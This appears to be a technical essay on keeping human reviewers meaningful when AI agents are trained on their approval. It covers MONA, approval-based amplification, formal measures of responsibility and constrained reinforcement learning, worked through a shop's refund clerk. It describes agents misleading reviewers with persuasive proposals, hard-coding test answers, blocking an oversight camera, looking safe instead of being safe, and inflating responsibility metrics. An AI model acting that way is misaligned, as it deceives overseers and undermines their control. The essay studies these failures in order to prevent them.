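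When the approval signal is poor, a developer can also credit each action with the rewards from the next few steps. In the camera environment, agents with very noisy approval needed this to do the task well, but looking further ahead also made them more likely to block the camera.

MONA can still produce a policy that is better than the person who trains it. Suppose r^A equals the future reward that an expert would earn if she took over after the action. MONA then trains the policy to choose, at every step, the action that would be best if the expert did the rest. By a standard theorem of reinforcement learning, this policy does at least as well as the expert from every situation. If r^A instead equals the future reward from the best possible continuation, the policy is optimal. Both results assume that the reviewer's estimates are exact.

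Some good plans begin with a move that makes sense only if other unusual moves follow. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. A reviewer would probably have given it a low score, and under MONA the eventual win wouldn't have changed that score. MONA is designed to lose such plans because a reviewer can't distinguish a brilliant plan she doesn't understand from a harmful one. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss too great for most systems in early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. They made an exception for properties where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

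### Faults within a single step

MONA does not change the reward for misleading the reviewer about the current action. The persuasive refund proposals from the earlier example need no setup in earlier steps, so they still earn more than careful ones. In the programming environment, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues think such single-step faults are often easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones, in which early steps can make the evaluation of later steps unreliable. That is plausible for a short program that a reviewer can read, but less so for a refund whose error lies in records the clerk never sees.

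Decoupled approval doesn't prevent persuasion either. A proposal's wording can mislead the clerk whether or not the agent carries the proposal out. Her error then depends on the action she scores, which violates the proof's assumption that it doesn't.

Removing the reward for a multi-step trick doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid it. An action that earns high approval for good reasons might happen to make a later trick possible, and that trick might then earn reward in a single step. A language model could also have learned to use such tricks before this training began. Farquhar and colleagues consider long tricks unlikely to arise by accident.

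### A reviewer with AI assistance

Since MONA can teach only what the reviewer can recognise as useful, developers might give her better tools. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyses *approval-based amplification*, in which the model she is training helps her judge. In the shop, the clerk could ask the model to search for earlier refunds and check the photograph before she judges its proposal. Training on her verdict improves the model, which then helps her with her next judgments. Each verdict rewards a single answer, so the scheme is compatible with myopic optimisation.

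The argument for training a model to win approval is that people can often recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced. The model might come up with ideas no person would have thought of, and its help might enable the clerk to judge longer plans. But the same training also rewards the model for fooling her, and the model now supplies part of her evidence. Hubinger warns that the model could become more likely to hide facts during checks. If the flaws in bad ideas take a long time to appear, the scheme may look more successful at first than it is.

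He adds another training signal to the scheme. The assisted reviewer also estimates the chance that the model will do something catastrophic, and training lowers that estimate. The model might learn to look safe to the reviewer instead of being safe. A shop could use a separate assistant that never trains on the clerk's approvals, so that the agent and its checker aren't rewarded for the same verdicts. The agent could still learn what the assistant overlooks, much as the loan agent learned to steer the fixed decision-maker.

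Hubinger also mentions a stricter kind of approval, which measures how closely the model's answer matches what the person would have done before seeing it. The clerk would first write down her decision, with the assistant's help, and the agent would receive approval for matching it. The agent would gain nothing by being persuasive, because she would already have decided. But it would also receive no approval for proposing something better than her decision, so it could improve only as her assisted decisions improve. Hubinger's analysis is conceptual and includes no experiments with either version.

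## How a reviewer's responsibility is measured

Decoupled approval and MONA limit what an agent can gain by influencing its reviewer, but they don't measure how much the reviewer contributes to a decision. A clerk who approves a refund after four seconds has made the payment possible, but the agent may have made the whole judgment. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed several ways to measure her contribution. The same approval can score anywhere from 0 to 1 depending on the measure, because the measures describe different kinds of responsibility.

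Suppose the clerk approves the €40 refund for the kettle, and the customer turns out to have copied the photograph from another shop's website. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish four senses of responsibility. The clerk's *role responsibility* is her duty to check refunds. Her *causal responsibility* is how far the payment depended on what she did. Her *moral responsibility* concerns whether she deserves blame, which also depends on what she knew and what else she could have done. *Legal responsibility* concerns who pays damages or faces a penalty, and a shop's internal rules on who answers for mistakes serve a similar purpose.

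A reviewer can be answerable for a result without having much control over it. A shop may make its clerk answerable for fraud without letting her hold a suspicious payment while she investigates. Douer and Meyer point out that the law may treat an operator as fully responsible for a bad result even if she contributed very little to it.

### Responsibility gaps and crumple zones

Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is held responsible for what it does. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that this stops being fair once machines learn, because the maker and the operator can't predict their behavior, even in principle. Society must then either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*,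 his argument depends on control. The less people can control a system or intervene in what it does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible.

Mandatory approval may only supply someone to blame rather than close the gap, even though a person can now stop every refund. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them. Her term *moral crumple zone* describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. If the clerk's name is on the false refund, the shop can record a clerk's mistake and leave the agent unchanged.

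*Meaningful human control* is a common name for what an approval step should provide, and the phrase became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. According to Douer and Meyer, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and others wanted operators to have enough information to make conscious decisions and the ability to intervene. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more general account in 2018, with two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons for or against an action. *Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

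A refund agent meets the tracking condition if evidence of fraud changes its proposals as the shop would want. A manager who understands the agent and answers for it could satisfy the tracing condition, even if the clerk approves every proposal without reading it. The account is therefore more useful for judging the whole arrangement than for measuring one reviewer's part in it.

### Whether the approval was decisive

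A simple test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened anyway. The test breaks down when a candidate wins an election 11–0, because no single voter made the difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), replaced the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility:

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the person's act decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one more vote could change the winner, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six has a degree of 1. Someone whose act wasn't a cause at all gets 0. According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, the measure matches, in qualitative terms, how people allocate responsibility.

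If one clerk must approve each refund, her degree of responsibility is 1 for every refund she approves, because nothing else has to change for her decision to matter. This is true whether she studied the order history or clicked without looking. If the software pays every refund that she doesn't reject, her degree is also 1 when she does nothing, because a rejection would have stopped the payment. The agent's proposal has a degree of 1 as well, since without it there would have been nothing to approve, and both degrees can be 1 because they aren't shares of a fixed total.

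With more reviewers, each one's degree of responsibility depends on how they all vote. If three clerks decide by majority and all approve, each has a degree of 1/2. If they split 2–1 in favor, the two who approved each have a degree of 1. The degree does not depend on how carefully anyone read the complaint.

A high degree of responsibility isn't always desirable. Suppose the clerk and an automatic fraud filter both reject a false claim, and either rejection would have been enough. The clerk's degree of responsibility for stopping it is 1/2. Removing the filter would raise it to 1 but leave the shop with a single safeguard. For systems that have to tolerate faults, Chockler and Halpern recommend that no single component have a high degree of responsibility for the outcome.

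Douer and Meyer object that the measure describes one past event whose facts are all known. Someone designing an approval process needs to know how much the reviewer will contribute on average across future cases with uncertain results. The shop can't use a degree of responsibility that equals 1 for every approval to choose between two screens, even if clerks catch far more false claims with one of them.

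### What the clerk knew and could have done

Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* as the average degree of responsibility over the situations that a person considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

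Before approving the kettle refund, the clerk might have put the chance of a false claim at 5%. Her degree of blame for paying a false claim is then 0.05, although her degree of responsibility is 1. If checking the order history would have raised her estimate to 60%, her degree of blame relative to what she should have known is 0.6. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used what a person believed beforehand, what she should have believed, and what she believed afterwards, without choosing one themselves.

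A persuasive agent lowers the first of these figures by making the clerk more confident. The agent's wording matters less if the shop judges her by what she should have known, but then someone has to decide how thoroughly a clerk should check each refund.

#### The cost of doing better

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a person did with the alternatives she had, and reduce the result if an alternative would have been costly. For a bad outcome φ, an action a and an alternative a′, the *degree of blameworthiness* is

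$$\max\big(0,\;P(\varphi\mid a)-P(\varphi\mid a')\big)\times\frac{N-\max\big(c(a')-c(a),\,0\big)}{N}.$$

P(φ | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome φ, and c is the cost of an action, which can include time, effort or danger. N must exceed the cost of every alternative, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The overall degree is the highest value among the alternatives.

Suppose 10% of refund claims are false, and a clerk who checks the order history catches 80% of them. Checking costs €2 of her time. She could also refuse every claim, which would deny €40 to the 90% of customers who are honest, an average loss of €36. With N = €40, the comparison with approving unread is:

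| Alternative | False claims paid | Reduction | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then decide | 2% | 0.08 | €2 | 0.076 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0.10 | €36 | 0.010 |

The clerk's blameworthiness for approving unread is therefore 0.076. If the queue is so long that each check effectively costs €20 in delays to other customers, it drops to 0.04. If she can't see the order history, her only alternative is to refuse everything, and the figure is 0.01. A low value may mean that she was careful or that the shop gave her no reasonable way to do better.

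The probabilities don't have to be the clerk's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warning, and argue for using the probabilities he would have had after reading it. Approving something without reading it is a similar case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the choice of N and of what counts as a cost remains partly subjective.

Requiring a second approval can lower each reviewer's blameworthiness. Suppose 10% of refund claims are false, two clerks must both approve each refund, and each clerk independently catches 80% of false claims when she checks. A clerk who trusts her colleague to check believes that skipping her own check raises the chance of a false payment only from 0.4% to 2%. If we ignore the effort of checking, her blameworthiness is that increase, 0.016, compared with 0.08 if she worked alone. If both clerks reason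 this way and skip the check, every false claim gets paid.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem when fishermen deplete a shared stock and each rightly expects the others to overfish. One remedy is to treat the group as a single agent. Treated this way, the two clerks could have lowered the chance of a false payment by 9.6 percentage points. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the question of how to divide a group's responsibility among its members to further research.

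#### Excuses

Another approach is based on whether the clerk has an excuse. By the definition in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024), she is *passively responsible* for the false payment if she could have prevented it while everyone else acted as they did. An accuser must name what she should have done instead. She has an excuse if, had other people acted differently, her choice would have turned out better than that alternative.

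If the accuser thinks the clerk should have refused the refund, the clerk can answer that the customer might have been honest. But the accuser might reply that the clerk should have run an image search and refused only if the photograph was a copy. If the search takes no effort and never makes an honest customer look guilty, the clerk has no excuse for skipping it.

This method identifies which goals, such as preventing fraud or answering customers promptly, the clerk failed without excuse. It doesn't reduce them to one number. To apply it after the event, the shop must know how everyone involved would have acted in each situation. Parker and colleagues call this a very strong demand, particularly where people are involved. They mainly use their definitions in advance, to help an agent choose a plan. A plan minimises responsibility without excuse exactly when no other plan is at least as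 good in every case and better in some.

### The part of a decision that the agent doesn't explain

Douer and Meyer measure the reviewer's average influence over many decisions. Their ResQu score uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a decision with two possible results, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 1 bit when both results are equally likely and 0 when the result is certain. If Z is the action finally taken, the score is

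$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_m,Y_a,Y_s)}{H(Z)}.$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action without any information about the case. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains after learning what the automation measured (Y₁ to Y_m), how it analysed those measurements (Y_a) and which action it selected (Y_s). The score ranges from 0, when these variables fully determine the action, to 1, when they give no information about it.

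In their main example, a weapon system labels objects as targets or not and a person decides whether to fire. Douer and Meyer simplify the formula there to H(Z | Y)/H(Z), where Y is the label. To apply this to the shop, suppose the agent recommends paying half of all claims and refusing the other half, and the clerk follows both kinds of recommendation equally often. The final decisions are then evenly split too, so H(Z) is 1 bit and the score is simply h(p), where p is how often she follows the advice:

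| Clerk follows the advice | ResQu score |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50%, by tossing a coin | 1 |

#### Random disagreement

The coin-tossing clerk gets the maximum responsibility score because the model assumes that no noise arises inside the combined system. Whatever the automation doesn't explain must then come from the person, and the formula has no term for the quality of her contribution. In the weapons example, Douer and Meyer also assume a rational operator who has her own source of information and departs from the advice only when that information justifies it. These conditions rule out random disagreement, which can occur in an approval queue.

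Suppose the agent's advice is right 80% of the time, for both payments and refusals. Two clerks each overrule it 20% of the time, and both get a responsibility score of 0.72. The first overrules it exactly when it is wrong, so all her decisions are correct. The second overrules it at random, so only 68% of her decisions are correct, compared with 80% if she had always followed the advice.

The same information theory offers a way to distinguish them. Let T be the correct decision for each claim. The information that the clerk's decision adds about T, beyond what the advice already contains, is

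$$I(Z;T\mid Y)=H(T\mid Y)-H(T\mid Y,Z).$$

This measure is 0.72 bits for the clerk who catches every error and 0 for the one who disagrees at random or tosses a coin. It isn't part of the ResQu model and requires cases whose correct answer the shop knows, such as planted refunds or decisions a manager has checked.

#### The agent's information and the mix of advice

The full formula can also give a careful clerk a score of 0. Suppose 20% of claims arrive after the deadline for returns, and this share is the same whether the agent recommends paying or refusing. The clerk follows the recommendations except that she refuses every late claim. If the shop compares her decisions only with the recommendations, she scores 0.37. But if the agent's data also include the dates, they predict all her decisions. The full formula then gives her 0 because she used no information that the agent lacked, even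 though she corrected its mistakes.

Scores also depend on how one-sided the advice is. A clerk who follows every kind of advice 99% of the time scores 0.08 if the agent recommends paying half of claims and 0.16 if it recommends paying 90%. The final decisions are less uncertain in the second case, so the same amount of disagreement makes up a larger share of the uncertainty.

Approval prompts are an extreme case. If every prompt recommends approval, the recommendation explains none of the variation in the clerk's decisions, so even one rejection in a thousand gives her a score of 1 under the simplified formula. If she never rejects anything, the formula divides zero by zero. A developer can get a more useful score by comparing the proposed action with the final one (such as a full refund, a half refund or a refusal) or by including the agent's other data.

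#### Better agents and lower scores

In the weapons model, Douer and Meyer prove that the person's score falls as the automation gets better at telling targets from other objects, and rises as the person gets better at it. In their numerical example, 20% of objects are targets. The person's score is below 20% when the automation's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and close to 0 when it is three times hers. She is almost fully responsible when the automation's sensitivity is a third of hers.

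When the person and the automation are equally sensitive, the person's responsibility score is 40–60% if their sensitivity is high and 60–80% if it is low. Poor advice adds little to the person's own judgment, so she relies on herself more. Scores also rise when the person and the automation weigh errors differently. When the automation was three times as sensitive as the person, a large difference in how they weighed errors raised her score from under 10% to 40–50%.

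A low score can therefore mean that a sensible clerk has a good adviser. Douer and Meyer warn that people who have little to contribute may lose motivation, or may interfere more than necessary to feel involved. Such interference would raise the score and probably make the results worse.

The calculation assumes that the system doesn't change over time. An agent changes during training, so pooling decisions from several versions can give a score that describes none of them. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at different times and checking whether it settles. A shop with fifty complaints a day would need weeks to do this for each version, because a low score depends mostly on rare disagreements.

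### More decisions than anyone can check

None of these measures shows whether the clerk had time to judge. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) start from two conditions for responsibility. A person has *authority* over a decision if she has the formal right to make it, and *capacity* if she can work out, in the time available, what it involves and how it might go wrong. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both. They mainly discuss software written by AI agents, but they say their argument also applies to payments.

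Let G be the number of decisions that arrive in a day and H the number that a reviewer can properly verify. If a growing shop sends its clerk 500 refunds a day and she can verify 40, she can understand at most

$$\frac{H}{G}=\frac{40}{500}=8\%$$

of the refunds she approves. She reaches that limit only by giving 40 refunds about twelve minutes each in an eight-hour day and approving the other 460 unread. If she divides her time evenly, each refund gets 58 seconds and she verifies none of them.

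Romanchuk and Bondar expect the second result. They argue that verification stops working beyond some ratio of G to H, rather than declining gradually as decisions speed up. Reviewers then approve based on signals such as a passed automatic test. They assume that each decision needs its own approval and that the organisation puts speed ahead of careful review. Neither assumption would hold in a shop that let its clerk choose 40 doubtful refunds to review and marked the rest as unreviewed, and some of its approvals would still mean something.

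The paper also argues that more automatic checks make the problem worse. A green tick for "fraud check passed" takes less time to read than a complaint, so a busy clerk reads the tick. After a while she may stop opening the order history, which reduces her capacity even if she has the same hours. This is plausible, but the paper has no data on it. Automatic checks could also free time for doubtful cases if the shop used them to shorten the queue.

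Romanchuk and Bondar say their central claim needs no data, because a high enough rate of decisions will exceed any fixed capacity. That is true, but it doesn't show which organisations have reached that rate. They call their notion of meaningful verification "intentionally normative rather than operationalized", so it sets a standard for what a reviewer should understand but gives no way to test whether she does.

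An ordinary approval record can't fill this gap, since an approval after careful study looks the same as one based on a green tick. The time taken helps a little, because if nobody could verify a refund in less than two minutes, every faster approval was unverified. But slower ones may also be unverified, for example because the clerk was on the telephone. Reviewers' capacity also falls during the day if they tire, as Anthropic's test with planted commands suggests they might.

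Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for an organisation. It can slow the agents down, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or let the system decide and accept liability for the results. In the shop, a manager could take responsibility for the day's refunds based on a random audit, so the clerk would no longer have to vouch for 460 refunds she hasn't read.

### What the measures require and how a policy could raise them

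To keep a responsibility measure above a floor during training, a shop has to calculate the measure from data it can collect. It also has to consider what the policy might change to raise the number. The last column below is inferred from the definitions, since none of these works trained a policy against its measure.

| Measure | What the shop needs to know | How a policy could raise it without better judgment by the clerk |
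|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | The approval rule and everyone's decisions | Send refunds to one clerk instead of a panel |
| Degree of blame | How likely the clerk thought, or should have thought, a false claim was | Make every claim look doubtful |
| Degree of blameworthiness | The risk and cost of each alternative | Propose more false refunds, so that she has more to prevent |
| Responsibility without excuse | Everyone's possible choices and their results | Offer an effortless, reliable check that she doesn't use |
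| ResQu score | Advice, final actions and the agent's data over many cases | Give less accurate or more one-sided advice |
| Share of decisions verified | Number of decisions and time needed to verify one | Bundle ten refunds into one approval |

The degree of responsibility is the easiest to calculate, but with one mandatory reviewer it is always 1, so requiring a minimum has no effect. The simplified ResQu score can also be calculated from a good approval log, as long as the log keeps both the agent's original proposal and the final action. Measuring blame and blameworthiness requires more information than that. A record of the evidence on the screen can help a developer estimate what the clerk should have believed, but the shop needs audits or experiments to find out how many false claims she would have caught by checking.

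Bundling can improve the measure while the work gets worse. If the agent combines 500 refunds into 50 approvals and the shop still assumes that the clerk can verify 40 a day, the share she can verify appears to rise from 8% to 80%, even though she has no more time for each refund than before. To correct for this, the shop would have to count the refunds in each bundle or the time needed to check them.

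A policy could also exploit the information measure that separates good corrections from random ones. If the agent is right 99% of the time and its advice is evenly split, the clerk can add at most 0.08 bits per decision. If the agent starts making obvious mistakes in 20% of cases and she corrects them all, she adds 0.72 bits. Her judgment hasn't improved, and the shop now pays her to undo errors the agent needn't have made. Testing her on a fixed set of planted refunds would prevent this, but it wouldn't show how well she handles the agent's own proposals.

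## Keeping responsibility above a floor during training

A shop can build a responsibility measure into its training objective, so that the agent has to earn approval while leaving the clerk a real part in the decisions. The methods come from *constrained reinforcement learning*, which trains robots, vehicles and other systems to earn reward while keeping crashes or costs within a limit. Applying them to a human reviewer extends the published work. The refund examples use made-up numbers.

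Suppose an auditor gives each decision a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the important evidence the clerk examined before she clicked. The responsibility measure R(π) is the average score when the agent follows policy π, and J(π) is the average approval-based reward, corrected for the clerk's mistakes. The *responsibility-preserving objective* is

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \ge R_{\min},$$

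where R_min is the responsibility floor.

### A floor compared with a bonus

Suppose a persuasive policy has a reward of 0.9 but a responsibility of 0.1, because its confident proposals leave the clerk little reason to check anything. A careful policy has a reward of 0.8 and a responsibility of 0.5. The shop sets the floor at 0.3.

A simpler approach would add a bonus for responsibility, or equivalently a penalty for lacking it, and maximise J + wR with a fixed weight w. The persuasive policy then scores 0.9 + 0.1w and the careful one 0.8 + 0.5w. The persuasive policy scores higher if w is below 0.25, and the careful one if w is above 0.25. At exactly 0.25 every mixture of the two ties, so no weight makes a responsibility of 0.3 the only optimum.

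A fixed weight also stops working when rewards change. With w = 0.3, training produces the careful policy. If the persuasive policy's reward later rises to 0.95, the break-even weight rises to 0.375. With w still at 0.3, training then produces the persuasive policy, and responsibility drops from 0.5 to 0.1. With a floor, the developer sets the minimum responsibility, and the training program searches for a weight that meets it.

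Some published rewards discourage human involvement. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) describes a controller for power networks that learns from operators' corrections. Its reward includes a penalty for human intervention, and training gradually reduces its dependence on the operator. That suits a system meant to become autonomous, but the same penalty would reward a refund agent for making the clerk unnecessary.

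### Finding the weight

The standard method turns the floor into an adjustable price. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, use it for problems in which some quantity has to stay at or above a threshold. For the refund agent, the *Lagrangian* is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(R(\pi) - R_{\min}\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The program searches for the policy that maximises this expression and the multiplier λ that minimises it. In practice, each decision receives its ordinary reward plus λ times its responsibility score. An even mixture of the two policies has a responsibility of exactly 0.3 and a reward of 0.85. The multiplier is 0.25, the weight at which the two policies have equal combined scores. It also gives the rate at which the reward falls as the floor rises. Raising the floor from 0.3 to 0.4 would require 75% careful proposals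 and lower the reward by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

The program finds λ by measuring responsibility after each round of training:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(R_{\min} - \hat R_k)\big),$$

where R̂_k is the measured responsibility and η is a step size. The price rises when responsibility is too low and falls when there is more than the floor requires. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, state the same rule for a cost that has to stay below a budget, so the signs are reversed.

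With η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, training picks the persuasive policy, which misses the floor by 0.2, so λ rises by 0.02 per round. After thirteen rounds λ is 0.26, training switches to the careful policy, and λ drops back to 0.24. The two policies alternate from then on. Their average over many rounds is the even mixture, but the final policy is always one or the other. If a developer stops after a round that picked the persuasive policy, the released agent has a responsibility of 0.1.

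The shop could instead release a random mixture of saved versions, or add the usual KL penalty, which makes the policy change gradually with λ and lets it settle on a mixture. Published guarantees don't rule out the alternation. Zuo and He prove that, with their algorithm, the total violation over T episodes grows only about as fast as √T, so the average violation shrinks towards zero. But in this total, surpluses cancel shortfalls, so the alternating agent has almost no violation after the first thirteen rounds, even though every second version falls 0.2 below the floor.

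The method also needs at least one policy whose responsibility is strictly above the floor. The careful policy meets this condition because it exceeds the floor of 0.3 by 0.2. Under this condition, Zuo and He prove *strong duality*, meaning that optimising the multiplier λ and the policy together gives the same best value as the original problem. If the floor were 0.6, neither policy would meet it and λ would rise forever. Programs often cap λ, and a λ that stays at its cap is a sign that the agent can't meet the floor.

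The shop may not know what the floor should be. It might want the clerk to keep as much responsibility as she had before the agent arrived, and estimate that level from a sample of old decisions. Zuo and He study thresholds that a program has to estimate while it learns. Their cautious version adds the margin of error to the estimate, so an estimated floor of 0.30 with a margin of 0.05 becomes 0.35. This reduces violations but can lower the reward.

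### An average floor and individual cases

The even mixture satisfies the floor, yet half of its decisions have a score of 0.1. The average also doesn't show which decisions have low scores. If 80% of refunds are small and score 0.35, and the 20% that are large score 0.1, the average is 0.30, but the clerk has the least influence over the largest refunds. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where a limit on expected cost may not be enough if a rare violation is severe. It suggests that guardrails on individual actions, and the clinician's authority over them, may be necessary.

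The shop could set a separate floor for large refunds, with its own multiplier and audits. It could also require a score of at least 0.3 for every decision. Only the careful policy would then qualify, and the reward would be 0.80 instead of 0.85.

A rule in the software can enforce a minimum for each decision more reliably than a penalty can. For example, the software could predict the clerk's score from the proposal and, when the prediction is below 0.3, withhold the approve button until she has opened the order history. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares the two approaches for controllers that choose how long to wait before their next action. One method overrode the controller's choice whenever a safety test predicted a violation, so by construction it never broke the hard limit. The other only applied a Lagrangian penalty, and its best saved version for a pendulum still broke the limit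 7.95% of the time. The final versions averaged 43.49%, with a standard deviation of 48.55 percentage points between runs, so some runs must have failed almost completely. For a simulated quadrotor, the penalty method's violations rose from 35.40% in the best version to 59.35% in the final one.

The pendulum test had a reliable way to predict a violation. Predicting how carefully a clerk will read is much less certain, and an override doesn't catch the cases that the prediction misses. Forcing the clerk to open the order history also doesn't ensure that she reads it.

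### How far one update can lower responsibility

The clerk's score depends partly on what the agent proposes, so a policy that changes its proposals only slightly can't change the average score by much. Write s(x, a) for the clerk's average score when she reviews proposal a in context x. If training replaces the old policy π with π′, the fall in one context is

$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a\mid x)-\pi'(a\mid x)\big)\,s(x,a) \;\le\; \tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi'(a\mid x)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

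The middle expression is the *total variation distance*, the total probability that moves from some proposals to others. The first inequality holds because scores lie between 0 and 1. In the worst case, all of that probability moves from proposals that score 1 to proposals that score 0. The second is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. Averaging over contexts preserves the form, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average:

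$$R(\pi)-R(\pi') \le \sqrt{D/2},$$

where D is the average KL divergence. Applying these inequalities to a reviewer's responsibility is a new derivation, not a published result. It gives these limits for changes of policy in the refund examples:

| Change | KL divergence | Largest possible fall in responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive proposals rise from 50% to 60% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Full refunds rise from 50% to 69% (training with β = 0.5) | 0.086 | 0.21 |
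| Full refunds rise from 50% to 97% (training with β = 0.1) | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The real fall is usually smaller. If persuasive proposals score 0.1 and careful ones 0.5, moving ten percentage points from careful to persuasive lowers the average by only 0.04. But a developer who doesn't know the scores has to plan for a fall of 0.10.

The allowances add up. Ten updates that each have a KL divergence of 0.02 from the version before could lower responsibility by 1 in total, which guarantees nothing. The developer can avoid this by measuring every update against one fixed reference policy. If the reference has a measured responsibility R(π_ref), the floor holds as long as

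$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le 2\,\big(R(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-R_{\min}\big)^2,$$

no matter how many updates the policy went through. With a reference at 0.5 and a floor of 0.3, the limit is 0.08, slightly less than the 0.086 of the mild training in the table. This has to be a limit on the KL divergence itself. The usual penalty discourages movement but lets the policy go further whenever the reward is large enough. The alternative to a fixed reference is to measure responsibility again after some of the updates and start a new allowance each time.

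#### When the reviewer changes

The clerk gets used to the agent over time, and her colleagues come and go. The analysis so far has ignored this by assuming that she treats each proposal the same way before and after the update. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* observes that clinicians may accept, modify, delay or ignore recommendations, so an evaluation measures a joint policy of the person and the system.

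Write R_h for responsibility with the clerk as she was and R_h′ for responsibility with the clerk as she is now. The bound then needs a second term:

$$R_h(\pi)-R_{h'}(\pi') \;\le\; \big[R_h(\pi)-R_{h'}(\pi)\big] + \sqrt{D/2}.$$

The term in brackets is the fall in her scores on the *old* policy's proposals. The shop can measure it by letting the old policy handle a few complaints after the switch, without telling her which policy wrote each proposal. If her average score on the old policy's proposals has fallen by 0.08 and the update had a KL divergence of 0.02, responsibility could have fallen by 0.18. A change in the complaints themselves, such as a wave of fraud after Christmas, would require another term.

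#### Why ResQu needs a different argument

The bound applies to an average of scores, but ResQu, the measure by Douer and Meyer, is a ratio of two entropies. Suppose the clerk accepts every recommendation to refuse a claim and rejects one recommended payment in a hundred. If the agent recommends refusal in 0.1% of cases, the simplified ResQu score is 0.92. If a new version recommends refusal in 1.2% of cases and the clerk responds to each recommendation as before, the score falls to 0.53. The KL divergence is only 0.019, so an averaged score could have fallen by at most 0.10.

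*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the ResQu responsibility score for yes-or-no advice depends on the entropy of the advice, the entropy of the person's action and the joint entropy of the two. A guarantee that the score stays above a floor during training would have to limit the change in all three. Entropy changes fastest when a decision is nearly certain. If the chance of rejection rises from 0 to 10%, the entropy of the decision rises from 0 to 0.47 bits. The guarantee would also have to keep the score's denominator away from zero, which is difficult when clerks approve nearly everything. A shop that uses ResQu does better to recalculate the score from decisions made with the new version of the policy and estimate the margin of error by resampling them.

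### Tasks with many steps

The bound for a single decision doesn't cover an agent that runs two hundred commands, because each command changes the situations in which the programmer makes her later decisions. If the agent combined unrelated edits slightly more often, it might not matter for any single approval, but it could leave her so confused after twenty commands that she approves the rest without reading them.

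*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with it by taking small steps. Each update raises the predicted reward, keeps the predicted constraint within its limit and keeps the average KL divergence from the last version below a set value δ. If the current policy already breaks the constraint, the update repairs that first. The original bound concerns a cost with an upper limit. Reversing the signs gives one for a floor. Let J_R be the expected discounted sum of responsibility scores and A_R the advantage of an action in terms of those scores. Then

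$$J_R(\pi') \ge J_R(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_R(x,a)\big] - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi',\pi)\big].$$

Here d_π describes how often the old policy meets each context, ε is the largest absolute value, over contexts, of the new policy's average advantage, and TV is the total variation distance. The first two terms predict the new total from data about the old policy. The last term allows for contexts that the new policy will meet more often. If the prediction satisfies the floor, Pinsker's inequality limits the shortfall to

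$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This guarantee is weak for long tasks. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ gives an average per step. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.02 and ε as low as 0.05, that average could still be 0.99 below the floor.

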